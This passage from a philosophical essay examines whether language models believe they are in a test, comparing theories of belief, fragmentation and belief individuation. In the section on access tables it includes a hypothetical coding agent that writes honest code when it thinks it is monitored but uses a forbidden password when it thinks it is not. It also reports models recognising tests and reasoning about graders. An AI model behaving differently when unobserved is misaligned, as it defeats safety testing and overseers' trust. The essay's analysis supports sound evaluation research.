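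The model clearly meets one condition and seems to fail three, so it is at best an in-between case, closer to not believing than to believing. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of March 2025 failed such conditions on many subjects. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles above eggs and sometimes eggs above waffles, though models answered consistently about widely known facts such as the capital of France. He also thinks conscious experience is part of what people care about when they ascribe beliefs, so a system with no experiences could only be an in-between believer in the ordinary sense.

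The failures in the table might have an excuse. A man who is stingy with his beer may deny having any while still believing that it is there, and a model that believed it was in a test might talk about customers just to play along with the scenario. For Schwitzgebel, whether to accept an excuse depends partly on how far the odd behaviour extends. The excuse is good if the model drops the pretence as soon as it has no reason to keep it up, but it fails if the model treats the shop as real except when somebody asks, because the model then fits hardly any of the stereotype for believing that it is in a test.

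Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the dispositional approach entirely. They argue that a belief doesn't incline anyone to do anything in particular until it combines with desires and other beliefs. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock and drank it anyway. Someone who believes it is 6:30 a.m. may get up or go back to sleep, depending on whether they have a train to catch. They say the example of beer in the fridge is misleading because most people want roughly the same things from beer.

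There is no typical way to act on the belief "I am in a test", so this objection is stronger for it than for most beliefs about fridges. A model that wants to pass will work carefully, one that wants to save effort will skip the backup, and one that objects to being tested may refuse to work at all. Schwitzgebel can reply that a stereotype already covers what a believer would do given various desires. In his example, a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor, and being ready to do so is part of finding them hideous. Moore and Botterill anticipate a reply like this and answer that the list of dispositions would become hopelessly long and still leave out what unites them, the content of the belief.

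Their answer is persuasive as a point about what beliefs are, but it is a weaker objection to Schwitzgebel's practical advice to describe a mixed case in detail before labeling it. Still, it means researchers can't infer a model's beliefs about testing from its conduct without separate evidence about what the model wants.

### Whether a number could do the work

Darrell Rowbottom, another critic of Schwitzgebel, thinks that degrees of belief (credences, numbers between 0 and 1) could explain in-between cases without any special category. Schwitzgebel had replied to this kind of suggestion that one number is often inadequate, because a person's dispositions can depart from the stereotype in many ways. Ben, for example, forgets that the bridge is closed, rather than deciding to risk it on a 10% chance that the bridge is open.

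The suggestion works better for the shop than for Ben. Let c be the model's credence that it is in a test, and suppose that it wants to avoid harm to real customers but doesn't care about imaginary ones. If L is the harm of losing a real shop's records and b is the trouble of making a backup, the backup is worth making whenever (1 − c) × L is greater than b. If L is a hundred times b, that is true whenever c is below 0.99. A model that is 95% sure it is in a test should therefore make the backup and still answer "probably a test" when asked, so the apparent conflict between what it says and what it does may just be caution.

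We can check this with the same calculation. If a precaution is a tenth as bad as the possible harm, it is worth taking only when c is below 0.9, so a model whose c is 0.95 should skip it. If the model takes burdensome precautions for trivial records and still says that it is almost certainly in a test, no single credence explains both, at least with these desires, and the model would be more like Ben.

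### An internal state with the right content

Moore and Botterill prefer representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and functions as a belief. On this view, Ben may have stored the fact that the bridge is closed but failed to access it when he was half asleep, or he may have two stored beliefs that conflict. Schwitzgebel had argued that representationalists must give yes-or-no answers about what someone believes, because a representation is either there or not. Moore and Botterill reply that a representation can be present but influence only some processes or operate only in some circumstances, so there may still be no clear answer to what someone "really" believes.

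Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, drawing on five conditions that various philosophers have proposed. The system's internal states should carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have come about through some process of selection. For the last condition, Goldstein and Levinstein point to training, which keeps changes to the network that improve its predictions.

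The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a powerful enough probe could have computed the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never represented a board. So the researchers changed the activations that seemed to represent a square and checked whether the model's next moves changed to match. They did, which suggests that the model was using the information. Later work found that Othello-GPT also relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb, so its representation of the board probably doesn't fully explain its play.

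The digital organisms may have met some of these conditions too. Evolution selected whatever state indicated that they were in the test environment, and that state changed what they did, but as far as anyone knows it did nothing else. A model's representation of a test could in principle combine with the model's information about graders, customers and deployment, and affect many different decisions. On this view, the organisms fell short because they lacked that flexibility.

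Having a representation is still not enough for having a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a probe could predict whether statements are true even if it were detecting something like desires, provided the model tended to want true statements to be true. Representationalists therefore also have to show that a state plays the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this, so instability remains a concern for them, because it is doubtful that a representation counts as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour steadily from one prompt to another. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief.

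For the shop, a representationalist would want to know what was going on inside the model while it made the backup. Since the weights stay fixed during use, the model had to form any belief about this particular conversation as it read the prompt, and hold it in its activations or in the text. There are at least three possibilities:

- The model represented the scenario as a test and used this in choosing what to do, for instance by working out what a tester would want to see. It then believed that it was in a test and did not mention it.
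- The model's activations carried the information that the scenario was a test, but nothing in the work depended on it until the researcher asked. It had the information but arguably not the belief.
- The model had only the clues, such as an implausible company name, and put them together when the question came. It did not have the belief while it was working.

The model could say and do the same things in all three cases, at least in this conversation. An interpretationist might see that as a reason to stop asking which case it is. Schwitzgebel makes a related argument about imaginary people who have the dispositions of believers but different internal machinery. We could invent a word and say that they only "schmelieve" things, but everyone would soon want a single word for both groups, because how people act, think and feel is what matters in ordinary life.

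This is a good argument about friends and colleagues, whom we can watch in all sorts of circumstances. But safety testers want to know what a model will do in deployment before they can observe it there. If a state representing the test is shaping the model's good behaviour, that behaviour may change when the state does. So even someone who thinks belief is entirely a matter of behaviour has a reason to look inside the model for evidence about behaviour nobody has seen yet. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about settling the matter on representationalist terms because researchers have far better access to the inside of a model than to the inside of a brain.

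### Setting aside whether the belief is real

Many arguments about what a model believes stall over whether it can believe anything. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this question by using the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself in the same way. The blogger Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers is stipulating what "quasi-belief" means, not offering a theory of belief. One can therefore say that Claude quasi-believes that animal welfare is important without deciding whether it has beliefs like a person's.

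The term "quasi-belief" is useful for a programmer who wants to know whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or Windows. A sceptic can also use it while denying that the model has genuine beliefs. The term can mislead if people hear it as "fake belief", since Chalmers leaves open whether the beliefs are genuine.

But calling them "quasi-beliefs" does not resolve the case of the shop, because the model's answer still suggests one belief and its work another, whether or not either belief is real. Chalmers allows that a model may be too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but he thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs about other subjects. That is plausible for a subject like where Paris is. But models are among their least consistent on whether they are being tested, which is the subject safety researchers most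 need to know about. Chalmers also attributes quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation, not to the underlying model.

### Doubts about beliefs in language models

Some writers think it is a mistake to start by attributing beliefs to language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. The paper's central argument is that a bare language model only predicts which text is likely to come next. A sceptic of this kind can explain the model's responses in the shop example as likely continuations of two different texts. Careful engineers asked to delete customer records usually write warnings and make backups, and people asked whether an odd-looking shop was real often answer that it probably wasn't. On this account, nobody should expect the two responses to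 agree.

This explains the mismatch without assuming any hidden beliefs, which is an advantage. But Goldstein and Levinstein reply that predicting well may require representing the world. A model that predicts the next word of a physics textbook will do better if it has learned some physics. Othello-GPT seems to be a small example, since it learned to represent a board to predict moves. Reinforcement learning also makes Shanahan's argument less direct than it was in 2022, because it rewards a model for completing tasks and not only for predicting what somebody would write. His warning is still a good reason to compare any belief ascription with a more mundane explanation in terms of likely text.

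Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that the model's answer means anything. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing that could determine this, because it turns "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind is under discussion. They say that any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens, or fragments of text, tend to occur together. If they are right, the model in the shop did not tell the researcher that it was in a test, but only produced a string that the researcher could read that way.

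A language model starts with the same numbers for "bat" each time, but its later layers update them using the surrounding text, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain. By the middle of the network, "bat" in a passage about a cave and "bat" in a passage about a cricket match can have quite different representations. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the model could not intend anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

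Even if the outputs are meaningless, the model could still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. The words may mean nothing when that person says them, but the person still has plenty of beliefs. If the outputs are meaningless, though, researchers could no longer treat "it was probably a test" as testimony. They would have to treat it as one more piece of behaviour to explain, which is roughly how an interpretationist would treat it anyway.

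Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They doubt that current methods measure them. Researchers ask a model how confident it is, put the same question to it many times and count the answers, or look at the probability it gives to a word such as "True". Each of these methods can go wrong. A stated confidence is one random draw from several the model might have given. The probability of a word is a probability about text, so it is not obviously a degree of belief in a proposition.

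Another problem with counting answers is that the count depends on settings the user chooses. One of these is temperature. The software divides the model's score for each possible word by the temperature, then turns the results into probabilities. If a model is choosing only between "yes" and "no", and the score for "yes" is higher by d, the probability of "yes" at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). When d is 2, the probability is 88% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. The model's weights stay the same, so presumably its credence does too, but the share of runs in which it says "yes, this was a test" changes. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling from the full range of words at a temperature of 1 would avoid this distortion, but they say that even then, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect what the model believes.

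All three methods also require the researcher to ask, so they cannot show what the model in the shop believed beforehand.

| View | Did the model believe, while working, that it was in a test? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Yes, if that belief and a plausible goal predict what it does in new situations; if nothing predicts well, it had no belief on the matter | Changing what the testers say they will reward |
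| Dispositionalism | In between, unless it was only playing along | Seeing whether it still treats the shop as real when it has no reason to play along |
| Degrees of belief | Perhaps to a high degree, with the backup as cheap insurance | Making the precautions more expensive |
| Representationalism | Only if it had an internal state that represented the test and guided its work | Finding such a state and altering it |
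| Quasi-belief | The same verdict as interpretationism, without saying whether the belief is real | The same evidence as for interpretationism |
| Shanahan's scepticism | There is no good reason to say so, since both the work and the answer were likely text | Showing that a belief predicts things that likely text does not |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye's scepticism | No, and its later answer did not mean that it was in a test | Showing that models can have the intentions that meaning requires |
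| Keeling and Street's scepticism | Possibly, to a degree that current methods may not measure | A method with a demonstrated link to the model's credences |

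## Fragmented belief: information available in some circumstances and not others

The model in the shop worked as though its customers were real and then answered as though they were not. People can be inconsistent in much the same way. In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once held three beliefs about Princeton that could not all be true: that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

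In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis might have behaved. Asked which way was north, he would point across the street if he was on Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he was on the train. Wherever he was, he would say that the street and the railway were parallel, and he would set off at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

No single consistent picture of Princeton explains all of this. If Lewis thought that the street and the railway both ran east-west, he should have pointed across the tracks when he was on the train. If he thought that both ran north-south, he should have pointed along the street. If he was unsure, he should have hesitated.

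Egan argues that it hardly helps to say Lewis held all three inconsistent beliefs at once, because it is unclear how someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible would act. They might choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometries. Lewis instead acted sensibly on one consistent picture when he was on the street and on another when he was on the train.

Lewis thought his beliefs had broken into fragments. A fragment is a part of a belief state that guides behaviour in some circumstances and need not agree with the other parts. Both of Lewis's fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, but each of the conflicting beliefs belonged to only one. When he put the fragments together, he decided that both the street and the railway ran northeast-southwest. Egan, borrowing from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, compares a belief state to a map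 that we steer by and a fragmented one to an atlas.

### Why a mind might be divided

Robert Stalnaker, another early defender of fragmentation, wanted to explain why people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. He treated a belief state as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, that a person has not ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in every world in the set. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that this credits people with far more logical ability than they have. If "the power is out" and "if the power is out, the computer won't work" are both true in all of these worlds, then so is "the computer won't work". People would also believe every truth of mathematics, since those are true in every possible world.

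If belief states can be fragmented, a person may hold the two premises in different fragments and never combine them. Egan describes a friend whose television went dark during a thunderstorm, and who then went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer to check email. The friend knew that computers need electricity, and would have said so if asked, but didn't use this knowledge when deciding what to do. Similarly, a language model could know that testers often simulate the user, and notice that its current user is strangely obliging, but never connect the two.

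Egan has also argued that fragmented belief can be useful. If people cannot help forming certain beliefs unreliably, keeping those beliefs separate from their others makes the beliefs less likely to spread by inference and limits their influence on action. Similarly, someone who leaves a philosophy seminar convinced that nothing ever causes anything might still want to play billiards, and it may be rational for them to rely on that conclusion only in seminars.

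Language models read a lot of unreliable text, some of it written to mislead them, so a quarantine could be useful to them as well, though it could also keep out true information. When Gemini 3 Pro edited a newsletter but took the news in it for fiction, it may have been using the information for the edit without letting it affect its beliefs about the date.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019) give a more exact account in *Fragmentation and information access*, starting with the example of phone books. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which list people by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book has the same information as an ordinary one, but a hacker who has only a number can use it to find the name at once.

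Human memory can be fragmented. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. An access table describes Jack by pairing each circumstance with the information he can use in it.

| Circumstance | Information Jack can use |
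|---|---|
| Someone gives him the name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him the apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

The table is a function that maps each circumstance c to A(c), the information available in c. From A(c) and what Jack wants, we can predict what he will do in c. For instance, he can send a letter to the right apartment, but he cannot greet his neighbour by name through the door.

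A plain statement about what Jack believes would not predict this. If he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and otherwise he should be able to answer neither. It doesn't help to say that he has no belief until one of the questions makes him form it, because something about Jack beforehand must explain why he can answer that question so easily. If it is a memory that he can recall when he hears the name but not when he hears the apartment number, we still have to list what he can use in which circumstances.

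The information available to a person can depend on what they are doing as well as on what they are asked. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who cannot say how a slot is tilted, or hold up a card at the same angle, but who can put the card straight through the slot. Egan adapts Stalnaker's case of a strong chess player who gives terrible advice, so that the player plays well and advises badly at the same time. A table of the information available in each circumstance may therefore need two rows for a single moment. A language model could likewise need different rows for what it writes in its chain of thought and what it does next.

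An access table leaves out the mechanism that makes information available. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with bookselling, in which a customer may care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the shop had it in stock or printed it to order. Their tables could describe the drinkers in the *Star Wars* cantina, who may share information even though their brains have little in common. The tables also suit language models, because using them doesn't require assuming that a model stores beliefs as people do.

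### Credences that depend on the circumstance

People are often unsure, and a table of plain information leaves this out. In a later version of the theory, Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) gives each circumstance c its own credence function, P_c, which assigns a degree of belief to every possibility. Under their rule, an agent in c should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c. In its simplest form, the expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P_c(w) × U(a, w), where U(a, w) is how good the result of a would be in w. An agent whose beliefs are completely unified has only one row, so the rule becomes the ordinary rule of decision theory.

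Their main example is about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. Professor Moriarty has someone offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence contradicts itself. The first part is true only if it is sunny, the last part only if it is windy, and the middle part only if it is not both. In standard decision theory, Watson must therefore be certain from the start that he would lose, but a real person in his position would need some time to see this.

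Suppose Watson's credence in the sentence is at first 0.3. Taking the bet immediately has an expected value of 0.3 × £95 − 0.7 × £5 = £25, so it looks better than declining. But Elga and Rayo treat thinking about the sentence as a third option. If Watson expects some thought to settle whether the sentence is true, he can plan to take the bet only if it is. That plan is worth 0.3 × £95 = £28.50, before counting the effort. Given his credence, he should therefore think first if the effort costs him less than £3.50. As he works through the parts of the sentence, his credence falls to zero and he declines.

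In Elga and Rayo's model, each logical discovery that Watson makes spreads to every row of his table. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, finds this too demanding, since Watson needs the discovery only for the bet. Egan's objection is important for language models because a model that works out in its chain of thought that it is being tested may not use that conclusion when it later chooses an action. A researcher who has read the chain of thought therefore cannot assume that the conclusion guided the action.

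Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing a belief when the table as a whole, rather than any single row, predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief, an idea they take from Schwitzgebel. They consider a crossword solver who knows the word "dreamt" but cannot think of a word ending in "mt". In the row for the crossword, the solver has a low credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. If high credence in any one row were enough for belief, the solver would believe both that "dreamt" is such a word and that it isn't. If belief required high credence in every row, the solver wouldn't believe that it is one, which also seems wrong.

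### An access table for a language model

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. The table describes a coding agent that may be in a test and can act on a company's systems, for example by deleting files or using passwords it finds. Each number is the agent's credence in the statement at the top of the column.

| Circumstance | "This is a test" | "Someone is monitoring me" | "This episode will change my weights" |
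|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reasoning about a coding task | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Choosing an action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Researchers have seen behaviour that resembles some of this. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised tests when asked but rarely mentioned them otherwise. OpenAI's o3 reasoned at length about graders but had no clear view of whether it was in training. The low credence in monitoring in the bottom row is hypothetical.

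If someone asks this agent about its situation, we would expect it to say that it is probably in a test, that somebody may be monitoring it and that its weights will probably stay the same. While writing code, it would pay a lot of attention to hidden checks. When choosing an action, it would treat the company as real and assume that nobody will notice what it does.

To predict what the agent will do, we also need to know what it wants. Suppose it wants points. Taking a forbidden shortcut earns it one point, but it loses L points for doing so if someone is monitoring. If its credence in monitoring is p, the shortcut is worth taking when p × L is less than 1. Let L be 3. While the agent is writing code, the expected loss is 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 points, so we should expect it to write the code honestly. When it has found a password it is not allowed to use, the expected loss is only 0.2 × 3, or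 0.6 points, so we should expect it to use the password. A tester who reviewed only the code would think the agent was careful.

An agent with different aims would need what the last column describes. If it behaved well only when it expected training to change it, then based on the table, we would expect it to behave better when writing code than when choosing other actions.

The table could be wrong in several ways. A researcher could vary the penalty and see when the agent stops taking shortcuts. According to the table, it should stop at a penalty of about 1.1 points when writing code and at 5 points when choosing other actions. If it stops at the same penalty in both cases, a single credence about monitoring is enough to explain its behavior. If the agent uses passwords freely but never deletes a file without permission, although the stakes are the same, then "choosing an action" is too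 broad to be a single circumstance.

Another possibility is that the agent changed its mind. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, requires ruling this out before saying that anyone's beliefs are fragmented. This is a serious problem for models. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, report that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. An agent that acts first and answers a question later may therefore have changed its belief in between. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model, though not with a person, by copying the conversation, then asking the question in one copy and offering the shortcut in the other.

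The agent might also have the same credences throughout but tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Its answers would then change with what the questioner seemed to want, even when the evidence about the test stayed the same.

The table also does not predict what the agent will do if, just before it chooses an action, someone asks whether it is in a test. The researcher would have to add a row for this case, or say which existing row applies, before running the experiment, because otherwise any result could be made to fit the table.

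### Whether fragments only redescribe behaviour

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments can be made to fit any behavior because they don't explain it. He uses a variation on Lewis's case, in which a man called Magellan has inconsistent beliefs about the streets of his town. A defender of fragmentation says that Magellan acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" means only that Magellan is disposed to act on the beliefs in that fragment, the defender has said only that he acts on a belief whenever he is disposed to act on it.

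The defender could instead find out when Magellan uses each belief. Psychologists have already learned that whether people remember something depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it, and on whether something in their surroundings acts as a cue. You might remember the capital of Oregon if you see the letters "Sal" but not without them. Norby says that once we have specified conditions like these, we can make all our predictions from them and don't need the fragments.

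He also doubts that these conditions divide beliefs into groups. There is evidence that the brain has a separate system for knowledge about animals, but a picture of an octopus can remind you of facts about octopuses without reminding you of any about spiders. So one belief can be available when another in the same psychological system is not, as in the Magellan case.

A defender might instead claim only that someone who believes something will act on it in at least some circumstances. Norby replies that people also act on things they merely accept for the moment. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk about "the man with the gold tooth" too, acting in this conversation as if the tooth were gold even though I know it isn't.

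Belief is especially hard to tell apart from acceptance in language models, because they spend much of their time playing along with whatever scenario they are given. A model could have "the shop is real" in its row for maintenance work because it believes this, or because it is going along with a story. Norby thinks a genuine belief guides behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. Checking whether the model still treats the shop as real when it has no reason to play along would help separate the two, but this sets a stricter standard for belief than acting on it in some circumstances.

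Egan, who defends fragmentation, acknowledges that some pairing of information with circumstances will always match what a person does, and that one is even easier to find if the person's values can also vary with the circumstances. Elga and Rayo, who also defend it, reply that each row in a table of such pairings should be narrow enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible but broad enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. This rules out a separate row for every action but leaves a lot of room for judgment.

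A stricter rule is to fix the rows before looking at the results. Suppose a model makes twelve yes-or-no choices that all depend on whether it thinks it is in a test. A table with one row per choice can match all twelve, but it predicts nothing. If a researcher instead sorts the choices into three rows in advance, one choice from each row fills in the table, which must then predict the other nine. Coin tosses would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting all nine right, so success would be hard to dismiss as redescription.

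### Information that is present but not processed

Schwarz has a different doubt. He thinks many failures to draw a conclusion don't involve a divided mind. Suppose a weak chess player knows the rules and can see the board, which together imply that one move is better than another, but the player chooses the worse move. On the fragmentation view, the player must have left out either the rules or the position when deciding. Schwarz finds this unbelievable, because the player was thinking about both. He would posit fragments only as a last resort. If someone says they are a vegetarian while eating a steak, he would first wonder whether they meant something unusual by "vegetarian".

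Schwarz's later post *Logical omniscience* calls fragmentation promising but crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail when they need seven or eight. The fragmentation models he knows of don't explain why the number of facts matters. He thinks the real problem is how a mind retrieves information and converts it into a form it can use.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops this into a rival theory, in which a system may contain information but not have done the processing needed to use it. In one of its examples, taken from Stalnaker, a machine receives two whole numbers. Part A works out whether the first number is odd or even, and part B does the same for the second. Together, their results determine whether the sum is even, but nothing the machine does depends on whether the sum is even until an engineer adds a third part that compares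 the two results.

The improved machine gives the same output for two odd numbers as for two even ones. Part A still registers whether the first number is even, but the machine as a whole cannot act on this information in any circumstance. The information is therefore not in a fragment, since a fragment has to guide behaviour in at least one circumstance.

The article also describes an argument by Bjerring and Tang. Suppose someone can see that one formula implies a second, and that the second implies a third, but not that the first implies the third. If both steps are available in a single row, the credence function for that row must also respect the combined step, because the function is coherent. The theory then predicts that the person will see the longer implication, but people often don't. A system that works through the steps one by one and runs out of time would miss the longer implication,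 as people often do.

Even Lewis's own case may not fit the fragmentation view as well as it seems to. On Nassau Street, he believed that the street ran east-west and that the railway was parallel to it. These beliefs imply that the railway did not run north-south, so the fragment must include that too. On this view, he would have said east-west if someone on Nassau Street had asked him which way the railway ran. But he might easily have said north-south, because he remembered that and had never worked out what his other beliefs implied. Elga and Rayo could add a row for questions about the railway asked on the street, but if they add a row each time a prediction fails, they concede Norby's point.

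The processing theory suggests a different experiment on language models. A model's prompt would contain all the clues that it is being tested, but putting them together would take several steps. If the problem is processing, more room to reason should help the model recognize the test, even when nobody mentions tests. If the problem is fragmentation, more reasoning of the same kind should help less than a change of circumstance, such as a direct question. The experiment would be imperfect because a model that reasons for longer may think of tests by itself and so change its own circumstances.

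### Fragments as separate stores

A more ambitious version of fragmentation is a theory of human memory. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, propose that the mind keeps information in separate stores, each consistent within itself but possibly in contradiction with others. People usually update one store at a time and may keep copies of the same belief in several. The beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to give up, which would explain why people cling to the belief that they are good and clever. The rival view is that beliefs form a single web, in which a change anywhere can affect everything else.

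Their evidence includes a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started. For one group, the next message corrected this. After a ten-minute distraction, 90% of the people who had seen a correction still referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire, for example by blaming the toxic fumes on burning paint. Yet more than 90% of the group who had read the correction in the next message remembered it when asked.

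These people used the correction when asked about corrections and the original story when asked about causes. We would expect this if the two were in separate stores, but the processing theory could also explain it, since people may have remembered the correction without working out what it meant for the fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit they have no idea how to tell separate stores from a single store that the mind searches badly.

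Another experiment is harder to explain with a single store of information. Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. Second guesses were usually worse than first ones, but the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either. This was true after both delays, and the effect was stronger after three weeks. If both guesses had drawn on everything the person knew, the second should only have added noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the guesses came from different stores, with partly independent errors.

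Bendaña and Mandelbaum also give rules for when a store opens, which Norby asked for. New surroundings create a new store, and returning to them opens it again. If you learn a word in a café, you should recall it more easily when something reminds you of the café. If the surroundings don't determine which store opens, the mind opens one it has used recently or, if there isn't one, the largest. When two stores that contradict each other are open at once, they merge, and the mind deletes the weaker belief or sets it aside. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call these rules speculative, and they suspect that beliefs are organized in some way between separate stores and a single web.

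This partly answers Norby. A researcher can tell from the surroundings which store should be open before seeing what the person does. The theory also predicts that beliefs will come and go in groups, which a list of cues for individual beliefs does not. But psychologists may find that the groups don't exist. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* says theories of this kind risk being "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

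A language model that believes a shop is part of a test should also believe, for example, that the customers don't exist, that the tool's outputs are simulated, and that losing the records would hurt nobody. Researchers could change the circumstances and see whether these beliefs change together. If they do, it is useful to say that the model has a fragment. If the model stops believing in the customers but still trusts the tool's outputs, a separate account of each belief would work just as well. Researchers would learn something about the model from either result, whether or not people have separate stores of beliefs.

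### Fragmentation and in-between belief

Schwitzgebel would say that someone like Lewis is in between believing and not believing that Nassau Street runs east-west. Elga and Rayo agree with much of this but think the label leaves something out. A witness to a crime might confidently pick thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, when working with a police artist, just as confidently help to draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness might have the opposite habits, picking out beardless men and describing a beard to the artist. Both are in between believing and not believing that the criminal had a beard, but the police should expect different things from them, and an access table shows what to expect from each.

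Another model in the same shop could do the reverse. It would delete the records without a backup, as though nothing were at stake, and then say the shop was real when asked. Both models are in between believing and not believing that they are in a test, but a tester would much prefer the one that makes backups.

Schwitzgebel could accept all of this, since a detailed enough description of how someone behaves would include everything in the table. Egan leaves open how different the two theories are.

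The fragmentation view and Schwitzgebel's account of in-between belief differ in what they predict within a single circumstance. According to the fragmentation view, someone acting on one fragment has a coherent picture of the world. If the model treats the shop as real while it is working, it should do so in everything that depends on the shop being real, which includes warning about the customers, making the backup and refusing to invent a missing address. A model that made the backup but then made up an address would be hard to describe as acting on a single fragment. An in-between believer could behave this way, because Schwitzgebel's account doesn't require behavior to be consistent within each circumstance.

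The two accounts also make different predictions about what happens when the circumstances come together. Suppose a researcher asks whether the shop is real just before the model starts work, and the model replies that it is probably a test. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's rule about merging predicts that the conflict will disappear, as it did for Lewis once he put his two pictures of Princeton together. The model should either stop protecting the imaginary customers or decide that the shop is real after all. On Schwitzgebel's account, there is no particular reason to expect this, since Ben realised that the bridge was closed and still drove towards it the next morning.

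If the model says the shop is probably a test but still makes the backup, that counts against the rule about merging. It isn't decisive, because the backup may just be an easy precaution in case the shop is real.

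## Which entity holds the belief: the model, the conversation or the character

If Ann says a shop is open and Bob says it is shut, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. Ann would be inconsistent if she said both. So before calling a language model inconsistent, we need to know that a single believer made both statements. This is hard to establish because companies run the same weights in many conversations at once.

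Suppose testers give one model two jobs at their simulated shop. In one conversation it deletes old customer records and writes "This is a test". In another it answers a complaint from a simulated customer and writes "This is a real user". The statements conflict because both conversations are about the same shop. If the complaint had come from a customer of a real shop, both statements could have been true, because "this" refers to a different conversation each time.

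Philosophers call the question of who holds such beliefs the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that it arises even for people who treat a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. The main answers lead to different conclusions about the shop.

| Believer | What it is | What the two statements amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, wherever they run | One divided mind contradicts itself |
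| Virtual instance | One model running on one conversation | Two minds disagree |
| Thread | One conversation, even if several models take turns in it | Two minds disagree |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which a model keeps one character | Two minds disagree |
| Model-persona | Whatever in a model produces a character, in every conversation where that character appears | One mind draws different conclusions from different evidence |
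| Role play | A character that the model acts out | Two characters disagree, and the model believes neither |

### The weights

A model can use its general knowledge about testing in any conversation, so that knowledge has to be in its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein note that its activations are only temporary. It therefore makes sense to attribute the belief "AI companies often simulate users" to the weights, but it makes little sense to attribute "this user is simulated" to them, because that belief is about a single conversation.

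Beckmann and Butlin summarise Chalmers's three reasons for denying that the model is the believer. A model is an abstract function and need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas a believer should change when it learns something. And it behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that no coherent set of beliefs fits it.

Self-locating beliefs make the problem worse. The same weights may be running in thousands of tests and many more real conversations at once. "I am being tested now" is true in some of these and false in others, so it is unclear what it would mean for the weights to be right or wrong about it.

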